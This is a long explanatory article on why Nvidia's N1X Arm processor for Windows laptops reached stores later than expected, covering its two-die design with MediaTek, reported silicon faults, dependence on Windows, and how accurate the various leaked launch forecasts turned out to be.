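# The delays of Nvidia's N1X Arm chip for Windows PCs, 2025–2026

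## The chip, and the steps between a design and a laptop on sale

The N1X is a processor for Windows laptops and small desktop computers. Nvidia, best known for graphics and AI chips, developed it with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. The trade press widely expected the chip in 2025, but Nvidia announced it on 1 June 2026, under the brand name RTX Spark. The first computers went on sale on 16 October 2026, the shipping date that *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices* (Roach, 2026) had given nine days earlier.

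Nvidia has not explained the delay in detail, and much of the reporting relies on a few unnamed sources. The suggested causes (faults in the chip, Windows, laptop makers' schedules, memory prices and weak demand) relate to different stages of bringing a computer to market, and different companies control those stages.

### The names

Nvidia first announced the silicon in January 2025 as the GB10, the chip inside a small Linux workstation for AI work called Project DIGITS. It promised the workstation for May at a starting price of $3,000. Nvidia later renamed the machine DGX Spark, and MediaTek (2025) gave 15 October 2025 as the first day of public sale.

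N1X is Nvidia's code name for the version of the chip that goes into Windows PCs, and RTX Spark is its brand name. *RTX Spark* (2026), the launch report by the German technology site heise online, describes the N1X as an end-user version of the GB10, and the two have the same core counts.

The name N1 is less settled. It was the code name for a smaller chip, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) relayed rumours of N1 models with 10 or 12 processor cores. But both configurations in the range Nvidia announced in September 2026 were called N1X, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* (2026).

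### Two dies in one package

A system-on-chip combines the processor cores, the graphics processor and the controllers for memory, display and power in one package. In the GB10 and the N1X, that package holds two dies (separate pieces of silicon). Nvidia (2025) called them the S-dielet and the G-dielet in its slides for the Hot Chips conference.

MediaTek designed the S-die, which has 20 Arm cores: ten fast Cortex-X925 cores and ten smaller, more power-efficient Cortex-A725 cores. Arm designs both types and licenses them to chip companies. Nvidia markets the CPU as "Grace", after its server processor, although the server chip uses a different family of Arm cores, as heise online's *Nvidia publishes details of the powerful GB10 combination processor* pointed out in August 2025. The article puts all the fast cores in one cluster and all the power-efficient ones in another, but Chips and Cheese's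 *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side*, which draws on tests of a DGX Spark, describes two clusters that each have five cores of each type. The S-die also carries the memory controller, the display outputs, USB and the PCI Express lanes for storage and networking.

Nvidia's G-die contains a graphics processor from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia also sells for data centres. The processor has 6,144 shader cores (the small arithmetic units that do the graphics and AI work), the same number as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5070 graphics card. The G-die has 24 MB of cache but no memory controller, so requests for data that isn't in the cache go to MediaTek's die over a link that Nvidia calls NVLink-C2C.

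Both dies share up to 128 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory. The memory connection is 256 bits wide and moves up to 9.4 gigabits per second on each line, for a theoretical maximum of 256 × 9.4 ÷ 8, or about 301 gigabytes per second. The link between the dies carries about 300 gigabytes per second in each direction. HWCooling's *GB10 or N1X?* noted that this is enough to pass on the full memory bandwidth, though the link uses some extra power and adds some delay. Sharing memory gives the graphics processor access to far more of it than most graphics cards have. It also makes each die useless without the other, so a serious fault in MediaTek's memory or display circuits also delays Nvidia's graphics processor.

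TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes both dies on 3-nanometre processes. The analysis firm TechInsights took a DGX Spark apart and found that TSMC had joined the dies with CoWoS-R, a packaging method the firm said it had not seen in a commercial product before (*NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis*, 2025).

Nvidia has described MediaTek's share of the work in different ways. In the launch release, Nvidia (2026) wrote that MediaTek had collaborated on the CPU design. In a joint announcement that August, Nvidia (2026) described the chips as Nvidia graphics processors integrated with MediaTek systems-on-chip. Even the S-die contains work by both companies, because MediaTek's design includes Nvidia's circuits for the link and some other blocks.

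### From tape-out to working silicon

The steps below are in rough order, but several overlap. A PC maker can start on a case before the chip exists, and programmers can write drivers against an emulated chip.

| Step | What it needs from earlier steps | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | A complete design that has passed simulation and emulation | MediaTek for the S-die, Nvidia for the G-die |
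| Manufacture | The final layout, from which TSMC's masks follow | TSMC |
| First tests of the silicon | Packaged chips, test boards, early firmware | Nvidia and MediaTek |
| Workaround or respin | A diagnosis of each erratum | Nvidia and MediaTek, with TSMC for a respin |
| Engineering samples | Silicon good enough to start an operating system | Nvidia |
| Laptop validation | Samples, a board design, early firmware and drivers | The PC maker |
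| Windows and driver support | Samples and a description of the hardware | Microsoft, Nvidia and the component suppliers |
| Production | Final silicon, a validated laptop, finished software, memory and other parts | The PC maker and its factory, with Nvidia for chip supply |

Tape-out is when the designers send the finished design to the factory. TSMC turns the design into masks, the stencils it uses to project the circuit onto silicon wafers layer by layer. According to TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (CPU from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026), MediaTek's die bears the marking "28AUG2024". Such markings are part of the mask pattern, so the date is probably that of the layout, not of manufacture. If so, MediaTek's design was well advanced about four months before Nvidia announced the GB10.

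Before tape-out, engineers can test only an imitation of the chip. According to Nvidia's slides, the project relied heavily on emulation, which uses special machines to imitate the chip, to check that both companies' hardware, firmware and software worked together. Emulators run much more slowly than finished chips, so they can miss faults that appear only after a very long or very rare sequence of events. These faults can go unnoticed until the first chips come back from the factory, and sometimes until customers have them.

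An erratum is a known fault in a finished chip. Errata are common. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on processor testing, counts more than 2,600 reported by Intel and AMD combined. One of them can make Intel's 12th-generation Core processors save a data pointer incorrectly under rare conditions, but Intel sold those processors anyway. Errata in the N1X would therefore be weak evidence for a delay, and it would be more useful to know what it took to deal with them.

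A workaround is often enough to deal with a chip fault. Chip companies publish errata sheets that list faults and ways to avoid them, and Intel and AMD can also load small corrections, known as microcode updates, into processors already in use. However, *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) notes that complex design errors require changes to the hardware. On Arm chips, workarounds usually go into the firmware or the operating system, so fixing a fault in the N1X could require Microsoft's help even if the chip itself did not have to change.

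When no workaround is good enough, the chip company orders a respin, a corrected version of the chip that requires new masks, new wafers and another round of tests. Engineers call each numbered revision a stepping. Insiders told heise online in 2025 that the display controller in the GB10's first stepping could output only one screen resolution, and that the fix needed new masks, which typically delays a chip project by several months. They also described a problem in the CPU cores that the engineers solved without new masks. Nvidia had given no official reason for the delay at that point.

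A respin alone would not mean the project was unusually troubled. Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, surveys the industry every two years. Its *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that only 5% of respondents on chip projects said their first silicon had succeeded, compared with 14.4% in 2024. *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, published by Semiconductor Engineering, puts the historical figure at around 30%, but Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, which makes the longer decline less certain. The latest chip figures come from 320 participants, and Siemens EDA reports especially strong participation from processor and AI-accelerator projects, which are reasonable comparisons for the N1X. Most projects in the survey were also behind schedule. A plan to launch in 2025 that left no time for a respin would have been optimistic.

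### From working silicon to a laptop

Once the silicon can start an operating system, Nvidia can send engineering samples to PC makers and to Microsoft. The PC makers then go through a series of trial builds, for which Instrumental's *EVT, DVT, PVT Stage Gate Definitions*, a guide from a manufacturing-software company, gives typical sizes:

- In the engineering validation test (EVT), the maker builds 100 to 1,000 working machines to settle on one design and find its faults. Up to about 40% of a complex product may fail at this stage.
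- In the design validation test (DVT), it builds 300 to 2,000 machines with production tools. The laptop should now be complete in function, and the maker tests both the design and the factory's ability to build it.
- In the production validation test (PVT), it builds 1,000 to 20,000 machines at production speed and intends to sell those that pass. Mass production usually follows without a gap.

This takes time even with a familiar processor. *Manufacturing starts on the new Framework Laptop in Taiwan* (Patel, 2022) describes how Framework, the company Patel founded, updated an existing laptop with a new Intel chip. The update still took nearly a year to reach the production line. When Framework developed a desktop computer in 2025, it used a second round of DVT to complete validation and finalise the firmware and drivers. A laptop can therefore stay in DVT for reasons outside the PC maker's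 factory. If Nvidia supplies a new stepping of the chip, or a driver arrives late, the maker has to repeat some tests.

The N1X also complicated the design of the laptop's main board. Its two dies need separate power supplies, according to heise online. Nvidia gave finished boards to the companies selling their own versions of the DGX Spark, but laptop makers design their own boards and had to find room for two supplies, each large enough for the chip's 80-watt peak. Laptops also need different cooling systems from desktops, because Nvidia rates the chip at 45 to 80 watts in laptops and 140 watts in desktops.

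Production can go only as fast as the slowest part allows. Instrumental names single-sourced parts as a common bottleneck, and only Nvidia can supply the processor for a laptop built around the N1X. The PC maker chooses when to start selling, but Nvidia's chip supply, Microsoft's software and the memory market limit that choice.

### Why an Arm PC depends on more companies than a graphics card does

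With the N1X, Nvidia had to help build the whole computer, whereas a graphics card goes into one that already works. For a graphics card, Nvidia supplies the chip and the driver, and its partners add a board and a cooler. The card fits a standard slot in a machine whose x86 processor runs Windows and the owner's programs.

Sinofsky (2012), then in charge of Windows at Microsoft, described the difficulty in *Building Windows for the ARM processor architecture*. PCs with x86 chips follow common specifications, so one copy of Windows can install itself on almost any of them and detect the hardware through standard connections. Arm chips had no such specifications, and Windows could not discover what was attached to them. Microsoft therefore had the firmware carry tables describing the hardware, which Windows reads as it starts. Linaro's *Windows ACPI Requirements* lists table entries for the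 lid, battery, temperature zones, displays, cameras and buttons. The chip company also has to write a graphics driver, which Sinofsky called "a significant undertaking of very complex code". He concluded that every Arm PC was a new engineering effort. Nvidia had experience of this work as one of Microsoft's three original chip partners for Windows on Arm.

Some of this has become easier. Arm has since published a hardware standard for PCs, though Juszkiewicz (2025), in *Future of BSA/PC-BSA/SBSA checklist page*, left open whether Arm's standards had changed the market. Microsoft also gained years of experience with Arm laptops, but almost entirely with Qualcomm's chips. According to heise online, the GB10 and N1X were the first Arm processors for Windows 11 from any other company. Only Microsoft could change the Windows platform, and Windows Central's *Windows 11 version 26H1* reported that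 the N1X, like Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2, needed platform changes that the 2025 release lacked.

Most Windows programs consist of x86 instructions, which an Arm core cannot execute, so an N1X laptop also depends on Microsoft's emulator, Prism, to run them. Prism translates the instructions in blocks while a program runs and stores the results for reuse. In documentation from before the N1X's launch, Microsoft described Prism as tuned for Snapdragon processors, and some of its performance features needed hardware that only the Snapdragon X series had. Prism was available on other Arm PCs, but Nvidia could not assume that programs would run equally well on its chip.

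Prism does not cover drivers that run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows on Arm FAQs* says these must be native Arm versions. Windows includes general drivers for many common devices, but for any other component, such as a particular Wi-Fi chip or fingerprint reader, the supplier has to provide an Arm driver before the PC maker can finish testing. Some games also use anti-cheat programs that install kernel drivers. Nvidia, which was promoting the N1X partly as a gaming chip, depended on game developers and anti-cheat companies to produce Arm versions of those drivers.

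## How the expected launch date moved, and which leaks were right

Before June 2026, Nvidia and MediaTek gave no known public date for a Windows PC with the N1X. The missed dates came from news agencies, trade papers and leakers, so how late the chip was depends on which reported schedule one believes.

### From the first reports to Computex 2025

In October 2023, Reuters reported that Nvidia had begun designing Arm processors for Windows (Nellis and Cherney, 2023, *Nvidia to make Arm-based PC chips in major new challenge to Intel*). Two people told Reuters about the project, but only one gave a date, saying that Nvidia and AMD could sell such chips "as soon as 2025". Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters also reported that Microsoft had given Qualcomm exclusive rights to make chips for Windows on Arm until 2024, so 2025 may have been the earliest Nvidia could sell a chip rather than the year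 it planned to.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Take on Intel With Arm-Based PC Chips, Reuters Says* (2023) gave the same year. It cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, but its headline credits Reuters, so it may not be a separate confirmation. SemiAccurate, a subscription chip-industry site run by Charlie Demerjian, may have reported Nvidia's plans before either outlet. In *A few more details about Nvidia’s N1 and N1X SoCs*, Demerjian (2025) wrote that the site had described Nvidia's laptop plans almost two years earlier, which would be mid-2023.

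In May 2024 Bloomberg asked the heads of Dell and Nvidia, Michael Dell and Jensen Huang, whether Nvidia had a place in the market for AI PCs. Dell answered "Come back next year" and Huang added "Exactly", according to Tom's Guide's *Dell and Nvidia teaming up on AI PCs?*. Tom's Hardware's *Dell hints at Nvidia-made chips for Windows AI PCs* took this as partial confirmation of an Nvidia processor in 2025. But Huang then talked about Nvidia's graphics processors, which were already running AI programs on PCs. That November the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes also expected Nvidia's first consumer processor in 2025, according to AleksandarK's *New Arm CPUs from NVIDIA Coming in 2025*.

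Many industry watchers then expected the chip at CES in Las Vegas in January 2025. Nvidia showed the GB10 there, inside the Linux workstation that became the DGX Spark. The next day Huang said that Nvidia had further plans for the processor but did not disclose them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO says company has plans for desktop chip designed with MediaTek* (2025). Digital Trends' *Nvidia may enter the Arm CPU market after all* quoted him from the investor presentation: "You know, obviously we have plans." Huang added that Nvidia would wait to tell people about them.

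HaYaO, an account on the social network X, made the most precise forecast of the period. It predicted that Nvidia would ship 3 million N1X chips in the last quarter of 2025 and 13 million of the smaller N1 in 2026, as Klotz (2025) reported in *Nvidia ARM SoC for Windows machines reportedly debuting in Q4, featuring N1X*.

Attention moved to Computex, Taipei's annual computer trade show. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and MediaTek may unveil jointly developed 'N1' Arm chips* (2025) traced the expectation of an unveiling to the German site ComputerBase. It also relayed a warning from heise online, which cited SemiAccurate, that technical problems could delay sales until 2026. Liu and Li's *Nvidia, MediaTek gear up for Computex debut of AI PC chips* (2025), published in DigiTimes on 13 May, said the chip would appear at the show but would not reach mass rollout until late 2026. Warwick's *Nvidia and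 Mediatek's AI CPU may not see mass rollout until late* cited a separate DigiTimes report that a consumer version, N1C, had already slipped to 2026.

Huang gave Nvidia's Computex keynote on 19 May 2025. *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025) lists among the announcements graphics cards, the DGX Spark, the larger DGX Station and a technology for building custom AI servers, but no processor for Windows PCs. MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, spoke the next day. MediaTek's *Our vision for the future is AI for everyone* (2025) mentions the GB10 but no Windows chip. Samuel Willetts, who attended Huang's speech and had been waiting for the Arm processor, wrote in Club386's *Nvidia reportedly won’t launch N1X SoC this year* (2025) that it was not announced.

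### The dates after Computex 2025

SemiAccurate reported a new delay on 14 July 2025. Demerjian (2025), in *Nvidia’s CPU dreams hit another delay*, says the expected launch had first moved to early 2026, then to later that year, and then back to early 2026 after Nvidia fixed a fault without a respin. That date held until another problem came up a few days before the article. SemiAccurate kept the new date for paying subscribers, so most readers learned it from other sites. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA's N1x CPU Hits New Roadblock* (2025) gave it as late 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new consumer desktop PC chip reportedly delayed well into 2026* was vaguer.

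A week later, DigiTimes reported a much shorter delay, to the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's desktop PC chip holdup purportedly tied to Windows delays* (2025) gave the earlier target as the third quarter of 2025 and said DigiTimes attributed the change to Windows delays, chip revisions and weak demand. The Taiwanese business newspaper Commercial Times also reported the first quarter of 2026 and expected details at CES that January, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA and MediaTek Reportedly Delay N1X Processor Launch* (2025).

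In September, Huang used the name N1 publicly at a press conference about a partnership with Intel. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang confirms the upcoming N1 APU* quotes him as saying the processor would go into the DGX Spark and "many other versions of products like that". He gave no date for a Windows PC.

SemiAccurate's *Nvidia Pulls A PR Stunt For The GB10/N1X ‘Release’* (10 October 2025) moved the expected release from shortly after CES to Computex 2026 and described the chip as about 18 months late.

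The chip did not appear at CES 2026 either. Nvidia's only consumer announcements there concerned software for games and computer vision for self-driving cars, according to Gizmodo's *It's Time for Nvidia to Prove It Can Do More* (2026). DigiTimes published a new forecast the same month, and outlets disagreed about the date it gave. The headline of Chen's *Nvidia targets 2026 launch for Windows on Arm notebook* gives only the year. Gizmodo, working from a machine translation, reported a notebook chip early in the year, with other versions to follow. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Arm-based N1X-equipped gaming laptops are reportedly set to debut this quarter*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, gave the first quarter, while TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new N1X and N1 gaming laptop chips rumored for debut soon* gave the second. Some outlets may have reported the date for the first chip and others the date for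 the later versions.

According to 3DTested, the Wall Street Journal expected Dell and Lenovo laptops in the first half of 2026. On 2 February, the YouTube hardware-leak channel Moore's Law Is Dead said its sources considered a launch in the second quarter or summer more likely than one in the first quarter, and one of them thought laptops could slip to August, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X ARM APU reportedly suffers from software issues* (2026).

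Around this time Huang talked about the chip again at Nvidia's year-end party in Taiwan. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Tips Hand On N1 AI PC Chip Plans* reports that he promised "low power consumption but excellent performance". In March, Tom's Hardware (2026) listed the N1 and N1X among possible announcements at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, but said it had put them last "for a reason", and Nvidia did not launch them there.

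By spring, forecasters expected Nvidia to reveal the chip at Computex. Commercial Times reported that Huang had booked the Taipei International Convention Center for 1 to 4 June, and The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Could Debut Its Arm-Based N1 SoC Mobile Processor at Computex 2026* (2026) relayed the suspicion that Nvidia would reveal the N1 at the show. On 25 April, Moore's Law Is Dead predicted that Nvidia would show the chip at Computex, laptops would go on sale in October, and wider availability would follow in early 2027, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X leak points to limited 2026 availability* (2026). Notebookcheck's *Nvidia announces new PC era* (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft began advertising a "new PC era" on the weekend before the show. Nvidia announced the chip on 1 June, and sales began on 16 October.

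### How the forecasts did

The table compares the main forecasts with those two dates.

| Date | Source | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reuters (Nellis and Cherney), one unnamed person | On sale "as soon as 2025" | No Windows PC in 2025 |
| Early 2025 | HaYaO on X, via Klotz | 3 million N1X chips in the fourth quarter of 2025 | Wrong; PC sales began about a year later |
| May 2025 | DigiTimes (Liu and Li) | Debut at Computex 2025, mass rollout in late 2026 | Debut wrong; first sales did come in late 2026 |
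| 14 July 2025 | SemiAccurate, date via TechPowerUp | Late 2026 | Right for sales |
| 21 July 2025 | DigiTimes, via Tom's Hardware | First quarter of 2026 | Announcement two months after the quarter ended, sales six and a half |
| 10 October 2025 | SemiAccurate | Release at Computex 2026 | Right for the announcement; sales four and a half months later |
| January 2026 | DigiTimes (Chen) | 2026; relayed as first quarter, second quarter or spring | The year was right; no laptops on sale in any of those periods |
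| Early 2026 | Wall Street Journal, via 3DTested | Dell and Lenovo laptops in the first half of 2026 | Announcement in June, no sales until October |
| 2 February 2026 | Moore's Law Is Dead, via Notebookcheck | Second quarter or summer, perhaps August | Announcement in the second quarter; sales about six weeks after August |
| 25 April 2026 | Moore's Law Is Dead, via Notebookcheck | Shown at Computex, laptops in October, wide availability in early 2027 | Right on the first two; the third is still open |

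Most of the wrong forecasts were too early. Several also treated the announcement, the first sales and sales in large numbers as one event, though for this chip they were months apart. A forecast of a "launch" in the second quarter of 2026 was right only if it meant Nvidia's speech rather than laptops going on sale. The April forecast from Moore's Law Is Dead was the most accurate, partly because it gave a separate date for each of the three events.

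That forecast also had the shortest lead time, coming five weeks before the announcement and less than six months before sales. By then PC makers would have needed firm production plans, so someone in the supply chain could plausibly have known the month. The channel was right about the dates but less reliable on power draw, which it put at 65 to 120 watts, well above Nvidia's own rating of 45 to 80 watts for laptops.

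SemiAccurate deserves credit for naming Computex 2026 in October 2025, almost eight months ahead, when DigiTimes' last published date was the first quarter of 2026. Demerjian (2026), in *Nvidia Finally ‘Launches’ N1X/GB10 At Computex*, pointed this out at the launch: "we said Computex 2026". But the site had already changed its forecast several times, moving between early, middle and late 2026, so one of its dates was bound to be right. The October article also forecast volume production in June 2026, not just an announcement.

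The "late 2026" forecast from July 2025 is harder to attribute to SemiAccurate. The free part of its article gives no new date. When the site reviewed its earlier timelines that October, it listed a release after CES 2026, then Computex 2026, then roughly CES again, but not late 2026. Either the paid part gave a date that SemiAccurate soon dropped, or the sites that relayed the article made the forecast more definite than it was.

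DigiTimes made its best forecast just before Computex 2025, about 17 months before the first sales, when it reported that its sources did not expect meaningful volumes until the second half of 2026. Two months later, in July, it reported that the chip would launch in the first quarter of 2026. Both reports could have been right if the plan was to launch in small volumes and then increase them, but most readers took the first quarter as the new date.

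### How many of the reports were independent

The ten forecasts in the table come from six original sources: Reuters, HaYaO, DigiTimes, SemiAccurate, the Wall Street Journal and Moore's Law Is Dead. Many more articles repeated them. For example, Ground News, which groups coverage of the same event, lists 15 articles on the July 2025 delay under *Nvidia N1X ARM CPU Is Reportedly Delayed Until Late 2026*. SemiAccurate was the original source of that story.

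Four outlets carried the warning that the chip might slip to 2026, but it originated with one of them, SemiAccurate. Tom's Hardware took the claim from heise online, which had cited SemiAccurate, and TrendForce took it from Tom's Hardware. On 7 May 2025 TrendForce (2025) wrote that heise online and SemiAccurate both suggested the possible delay, so a reader could have mistaken one claim for several.

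For the delay reported in July 2025, there were two clear originals, SemiAccurate and DigiTimes. They agreed that Nvidia was still revising the chip, but DigiTimes gave other causes as well and a date months earlier, which suggests that it was not simply rewriting SemiAccurate. Two further candidates are doubtful:

- Jukan, an account on X, also reported hardware defects. Tom's Hardware used it as a second source but warned that it might only be repeating SemiAccurate. Jukan also posted the DigiTimes report a week later, and Tom's Guide's *Nvidia N1X CPU delayed once again* (2025) took DigiTimes' claims from that post.
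- Commercial Times gave the same three causes and the same new quarter as DigiTimes, no more than two days later. It added some details of its own, including a manufacturing process for the chip, so it may have had its own source or may have built on DigiTimes.

Separate newsrooms may have relied on the same people. Dell, Lenovo and a few Taiwanese manufacturers would all have heard Nvidia's schedule from Nvidia. If Nvidia gave them an optimistic date, several reporters could each have confirmed it with a different source and all been wrong.

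### What each kind of leak could show

The benchmark results were the most concrete leaks of 2025, but they were among the least useful for predicting the launch date. The program Geekbench measures a computer's speed and posts the score and a description of the machine in a public database. One entry, which TechPowerUp noticed around June 2025, shows a chip labelled "NVIDIA N1x" with 20 cores and 128 GB of memory on an HP board numbered 8EA3. The chip scored 3,096 points on one core and 18,837 on all 20.

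If the entry was genuine, the chip could complete a demanding test about 16 months before the first sales. But the machine was running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, so the result did not show how well the chip ran Windows. TechPowerUp believed the HP machine was a development notebook, but a DGX Spark also has 20 cores and 128 GB of memory and runs Linux. The label does not show which it was, because Huang later used the name N1 for the processor in the DGX Spark.

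Early benchmark scores were also a poor guide to the N1X's speed. In May 2025 DigiTimes wrote that the chip trailed some other Arm PC chips in benchmarks and that this had worried people in the industry. By July Club386 was comparing leaked scores with those of fast desktop processors from Intel and AMD. Engineers often run early chips at reduced speeds or with unfinished firmware, so either set of scores could have been accurate for the machine tested.

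In April 2026, photographs of a circuit board surfaced that were better evidence of a PC. A seller on Goofish, a Chinese second-hand marketplace, offered the board for 9,999 yuan (about $1,400). TweakTown's *NVIDIA's N1 SoC pictured on an engineering board with 128GB of memory* (2026) describes eight SK Hynix memory chips, two slots for solid-state drives, an HDMI port, USB ports and a headphone socket. Tom's Hardware, in *Alleged images of the long-awaited Nvidia N1/N1X SoC surface on laptop motherboard*, judged from the board's small size and large cutout that it probably came from a 14-inch laptop.

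The board showed that somebody had fitted the chip, its memory and its power supply into a laptop-sized space. A photograph can't establish that the chip was in final validation, though TweakTown took the board as a sign that it was. PC makers build hundreds of machines in each round of trials, and a board on a second-hand site could be left over from a round that ended months earlier. Computex was less than eight weeks away when the pictures appeared, but buyers had to wait another six months.

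Traces in PC makers' own systems show that a company was preparing a product. *Nvidia N1X spotted online ahead of rumoured Computex launch* (Ganti, 2026) reported that the N1X had appeared on a Lenovo login page in May 2026. The chip had also appeared in a shipping record for a Dell laptop in January 2026. These traces are hard to explain if no laptop existed, but companies also name and ship prototypes of products that are far from going on sale.

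Supply-chain reports can contain actual dates, because a manufacturer has to know when to reserve capacity and order parts, but a plan can change after the reporter has heard it. For example, DigiTimes had reported that MediaTek reserved an unusually large amount of chip-packaging capacity around the end of 2024. That would fit a plan for high-volume sales in 2025, but nobody outside the companies knew which product the capacity was for. HaYaO's shipment figures may also have come from a real plan, but their precision was not evidence that Nvidia would carry it out.

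Of the sources here, only unnamed insiders could explain why a date had moved. An engineer may know that a fault exists, but the new date still depends on an estimate of how long the repair will take. In SemiAccurate's own timeline, for example, the date moved earlier again when Nvidia found a fix that needed no new silicon. Outsiders can also do little to check such a source until the product appears, and both SemiAccurate and Moore's Law Is Dead depend on an audience that wants to hear about trouble at large companies.

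Huang's four-day booking of the convention centre was the simplest clue, and a good one for the date of an event, because it committed Nvidia to being there. It did not commit the company to presenting a particular product, however, and Huang had also given a keynote at Computex in 2025.

### In what sense the chip was late

Nvidia had announced no launch date for a Windows PC, so the N1X was not "delayed" in the usual sense of missing an announced date. Nvidia did miss one with the DGX Spark, which it promised for May 2025 and put on general sale on 15 October. For PCs, Huang had only said "Exactly" in reply to a vague remark about AI PCs in May 2024. Nvidia declined to give details in January 2025, and when it named the N1 at a press conference that September, it gave no date. Tom's Hardware still wrote afterwards that Nvidia had never officially unveiled the N1 or N1X.

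SemiAccurate has argued that Nvidia did make a commitment, because Huang described the devices as being in "full production" at Computex 2024. The site added about five months for manufacture, expected chips in stores around the start of 2025, and counted its 18 months of delay from then. That starting point is doubtful because the date on MediaTek's die, 28 August 2024, is almost three months after the show, and a chip whose layout was unfinished could not have been in full production. Huang's remark also referred to manufacturing and did not include a launch date for laptops.

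The N1X was late relative to the schedule that PC makers and suppliers were reportedly working to. SemiAccurate wrote that Dell had counted on volume production of the chip in June 2025 and that some PC makers had built their autumn 2025 range around it. DigiTimes put the platform's arrival in the third quarter of 2025, and HaYaO put shipments in the fourth. All three accounts are consistent with laptops launching in autumn 2025. Nvidia has not confirmed any of this, but a layout dated August 2024 makes such a plan believable, if optimistic.

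The length of the delay varies by more than a year with the starting point:

| Starting point | Months to announcement (1 June 2026) | Months to first sales (16 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025, from SemiAccurate's "full production" argument | 17 | 21½ |
| Nvidia's Computex keynote, 19 May 2025 | 12 | 17 |
| Third quarter of 2025, the earlier target reported with DigiTimes' new date | 8 to 11 | 12½ to 15½ |
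| First general sale of the DGX Spark, 15 October 2025 | 7½ | 12 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, from HaYaO | 5 to 8 | 9½ to 12½ |
| CES, early January 2026 | 5 | 9 |

The 17-month figure, counted from Computex 2025 to the first sales, overstates the delay because it compares an expected announcement with an actual sale. In 2026, laptops went on sale four and a half months after Nvidia announced the chip. If Nvidia had announced it on 19 May 2025 and the gap had been the same, laptops would have gone on sale in early October 2025.

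That is about a year before they did, and two other comparisons give a similar result. The reported plans for autumn 2025 imply a delay of roughly 12 months. The DGX Spark, a Linux workstation with the same silicon, went on general sale one year and one day before the first Windows machines. This second comparison does not depend on any leak, but it measures the delay relative to the workstation, which was itself about five months later than Nvidia had promised.

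## The reported defects in the chip

Faults in the silicon were one of the first explanations reporters gave for the N1X's delay. Most of the public claims about these faults come from SemiAccurate. Non-subscribers can read only the first few paragraphs of the site's articles, so they can learn when it reported a problem but rarely the technical details.

### What SemiAccurate made public

In the first article, *Upcoming Nvidia chip delayed due to major problems* (21 April 2025), Demerjian wrote that a serious problem had already delayed an Nvidia chip by months, "with no fix in sight". He said Nvidia was blaming its partners, including Microsoft, but he saw only "a slim window of doubt" that the fault was Nvidia's own. The free text ends with the questions of which chip it is and what is wrong with it. TipRanks, an investor site, repeated the story without answering either.

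Demerjian published a follow-up on 28 April with the words "another showstopper bug" in its subtitle, as listed in *Monthly Archives* (Demerjian, 2025). In its free paragraphs, he wrote that the trouble affected more devices and that there was "another painful silicon problem". He offered subscribers a technical reason for the length of the delay but still did not name the chip in public. He had named the N1 and N1X in an article on 15 April, but he mentioned no defect in the free part of it.

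Demerjian made the connection on 14 July by naming the N1 and N1X in an article labelled as the third part of the story. He credited Nvidia with fixing the original problem "without a silicon update" and reported a new one, which he said multiple sources had confirmed. The free part of the article does not describe the new problem or say whether it needed new silicon. TechPowerUp reported that it might. According to Tom's Hardware, the X account Jukan wrote of "critical hardware defects" that required a respin.

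On 10 October, SemiAccurate explained the latest delay, from shortly after CES to Computex 2026, as "Two main errors and one problem. For now." The rest of the article is available only to subscribers. In the free part, SemiAccurate also mentions devices that could not run Windows stably and a long list of serious errata, but it mostly accuses Nvidia of using DGX Spark review units as a publicity stunt.

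The number of faults is unclear from these articles. If the two April problems, the July problem and the three from October were all different, there were six. If the October list included the second April problem and the July one, there were four.

The free text in the series first named a part of the chip on 31 May 2026, the eve of the launch, when Demerjian listed "the display controller woes" and "the power delivery problems". He did not say when either began or whether Nvidia had solved it. He also recalled that the site had called the chip "broken and unfixable". Taken literally, that was wrong, because the chip went on sale and SemiAccurate had reported a successful fix. He may have meant that some errata would stay in the silicon and software would have to work around them, but that is true of most processors.

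### Why such faults could matter more in a laptop

Nobody has published a diagnosis of either fault. General engineering principles can explain why a fault that is acceptable in a desktop might make a laptop unsaleable, but they are not evidence of what went wrong in this chip.

A display controller reads the finished picture from memory many times a second and sends it to the screen with the timing the screen expects. In a laptop, it has to drive the built-in panel at its native resolution, and PC makers usually offer several panels. It may also have to run an external monitor at the same time, restore the picture when the lid opens, and refresh the screen less often to save battery. If one of these functions fails, the PC maker can't sell the laptop, even if the processor cores work well. Heise online described a controller that could output only one resolution, which would have ruled out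 most panels and many external monitors.

A small AI workstation may not need a screen. When Huang presented the DGX Spark, under its earlier name, at CES in January 2025, he said that owners could access it "like a cloud supercomputer" or use it as a workstation, according to a machine transcript by UniScribe. A programmer who connects to it over a network might never notice a display fault.

"Power delivery" is a vaguer term. It can mean the wiring that carries current to the transistors, the voltage regulators on the main board, or USB Power Delivery, the standard many laptops use for charging. SemiAccurate's free text does not show which it meant.

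If the problem lay in the chip or its voltage regulators, sudden changes in load would be the likely cause. When many cores wake at once, the current jumps, and if the supply responds too slowly, the voltage dips and causes errors in the circuits. Engineers can often avoid this by raising the voltage, lowering the clock speed or keeping the chip out of its deepest sleep states. Raising the voltage increases power use, because switching power grows roughly with the square of the voltage. A 5% increase in voltage raises switching power by about 10%, so a chip using 80 watts for switching would need about 88. A desktop can handle this with a larger cooler and a stronger power supply, but a thin laptop may not have room for either.

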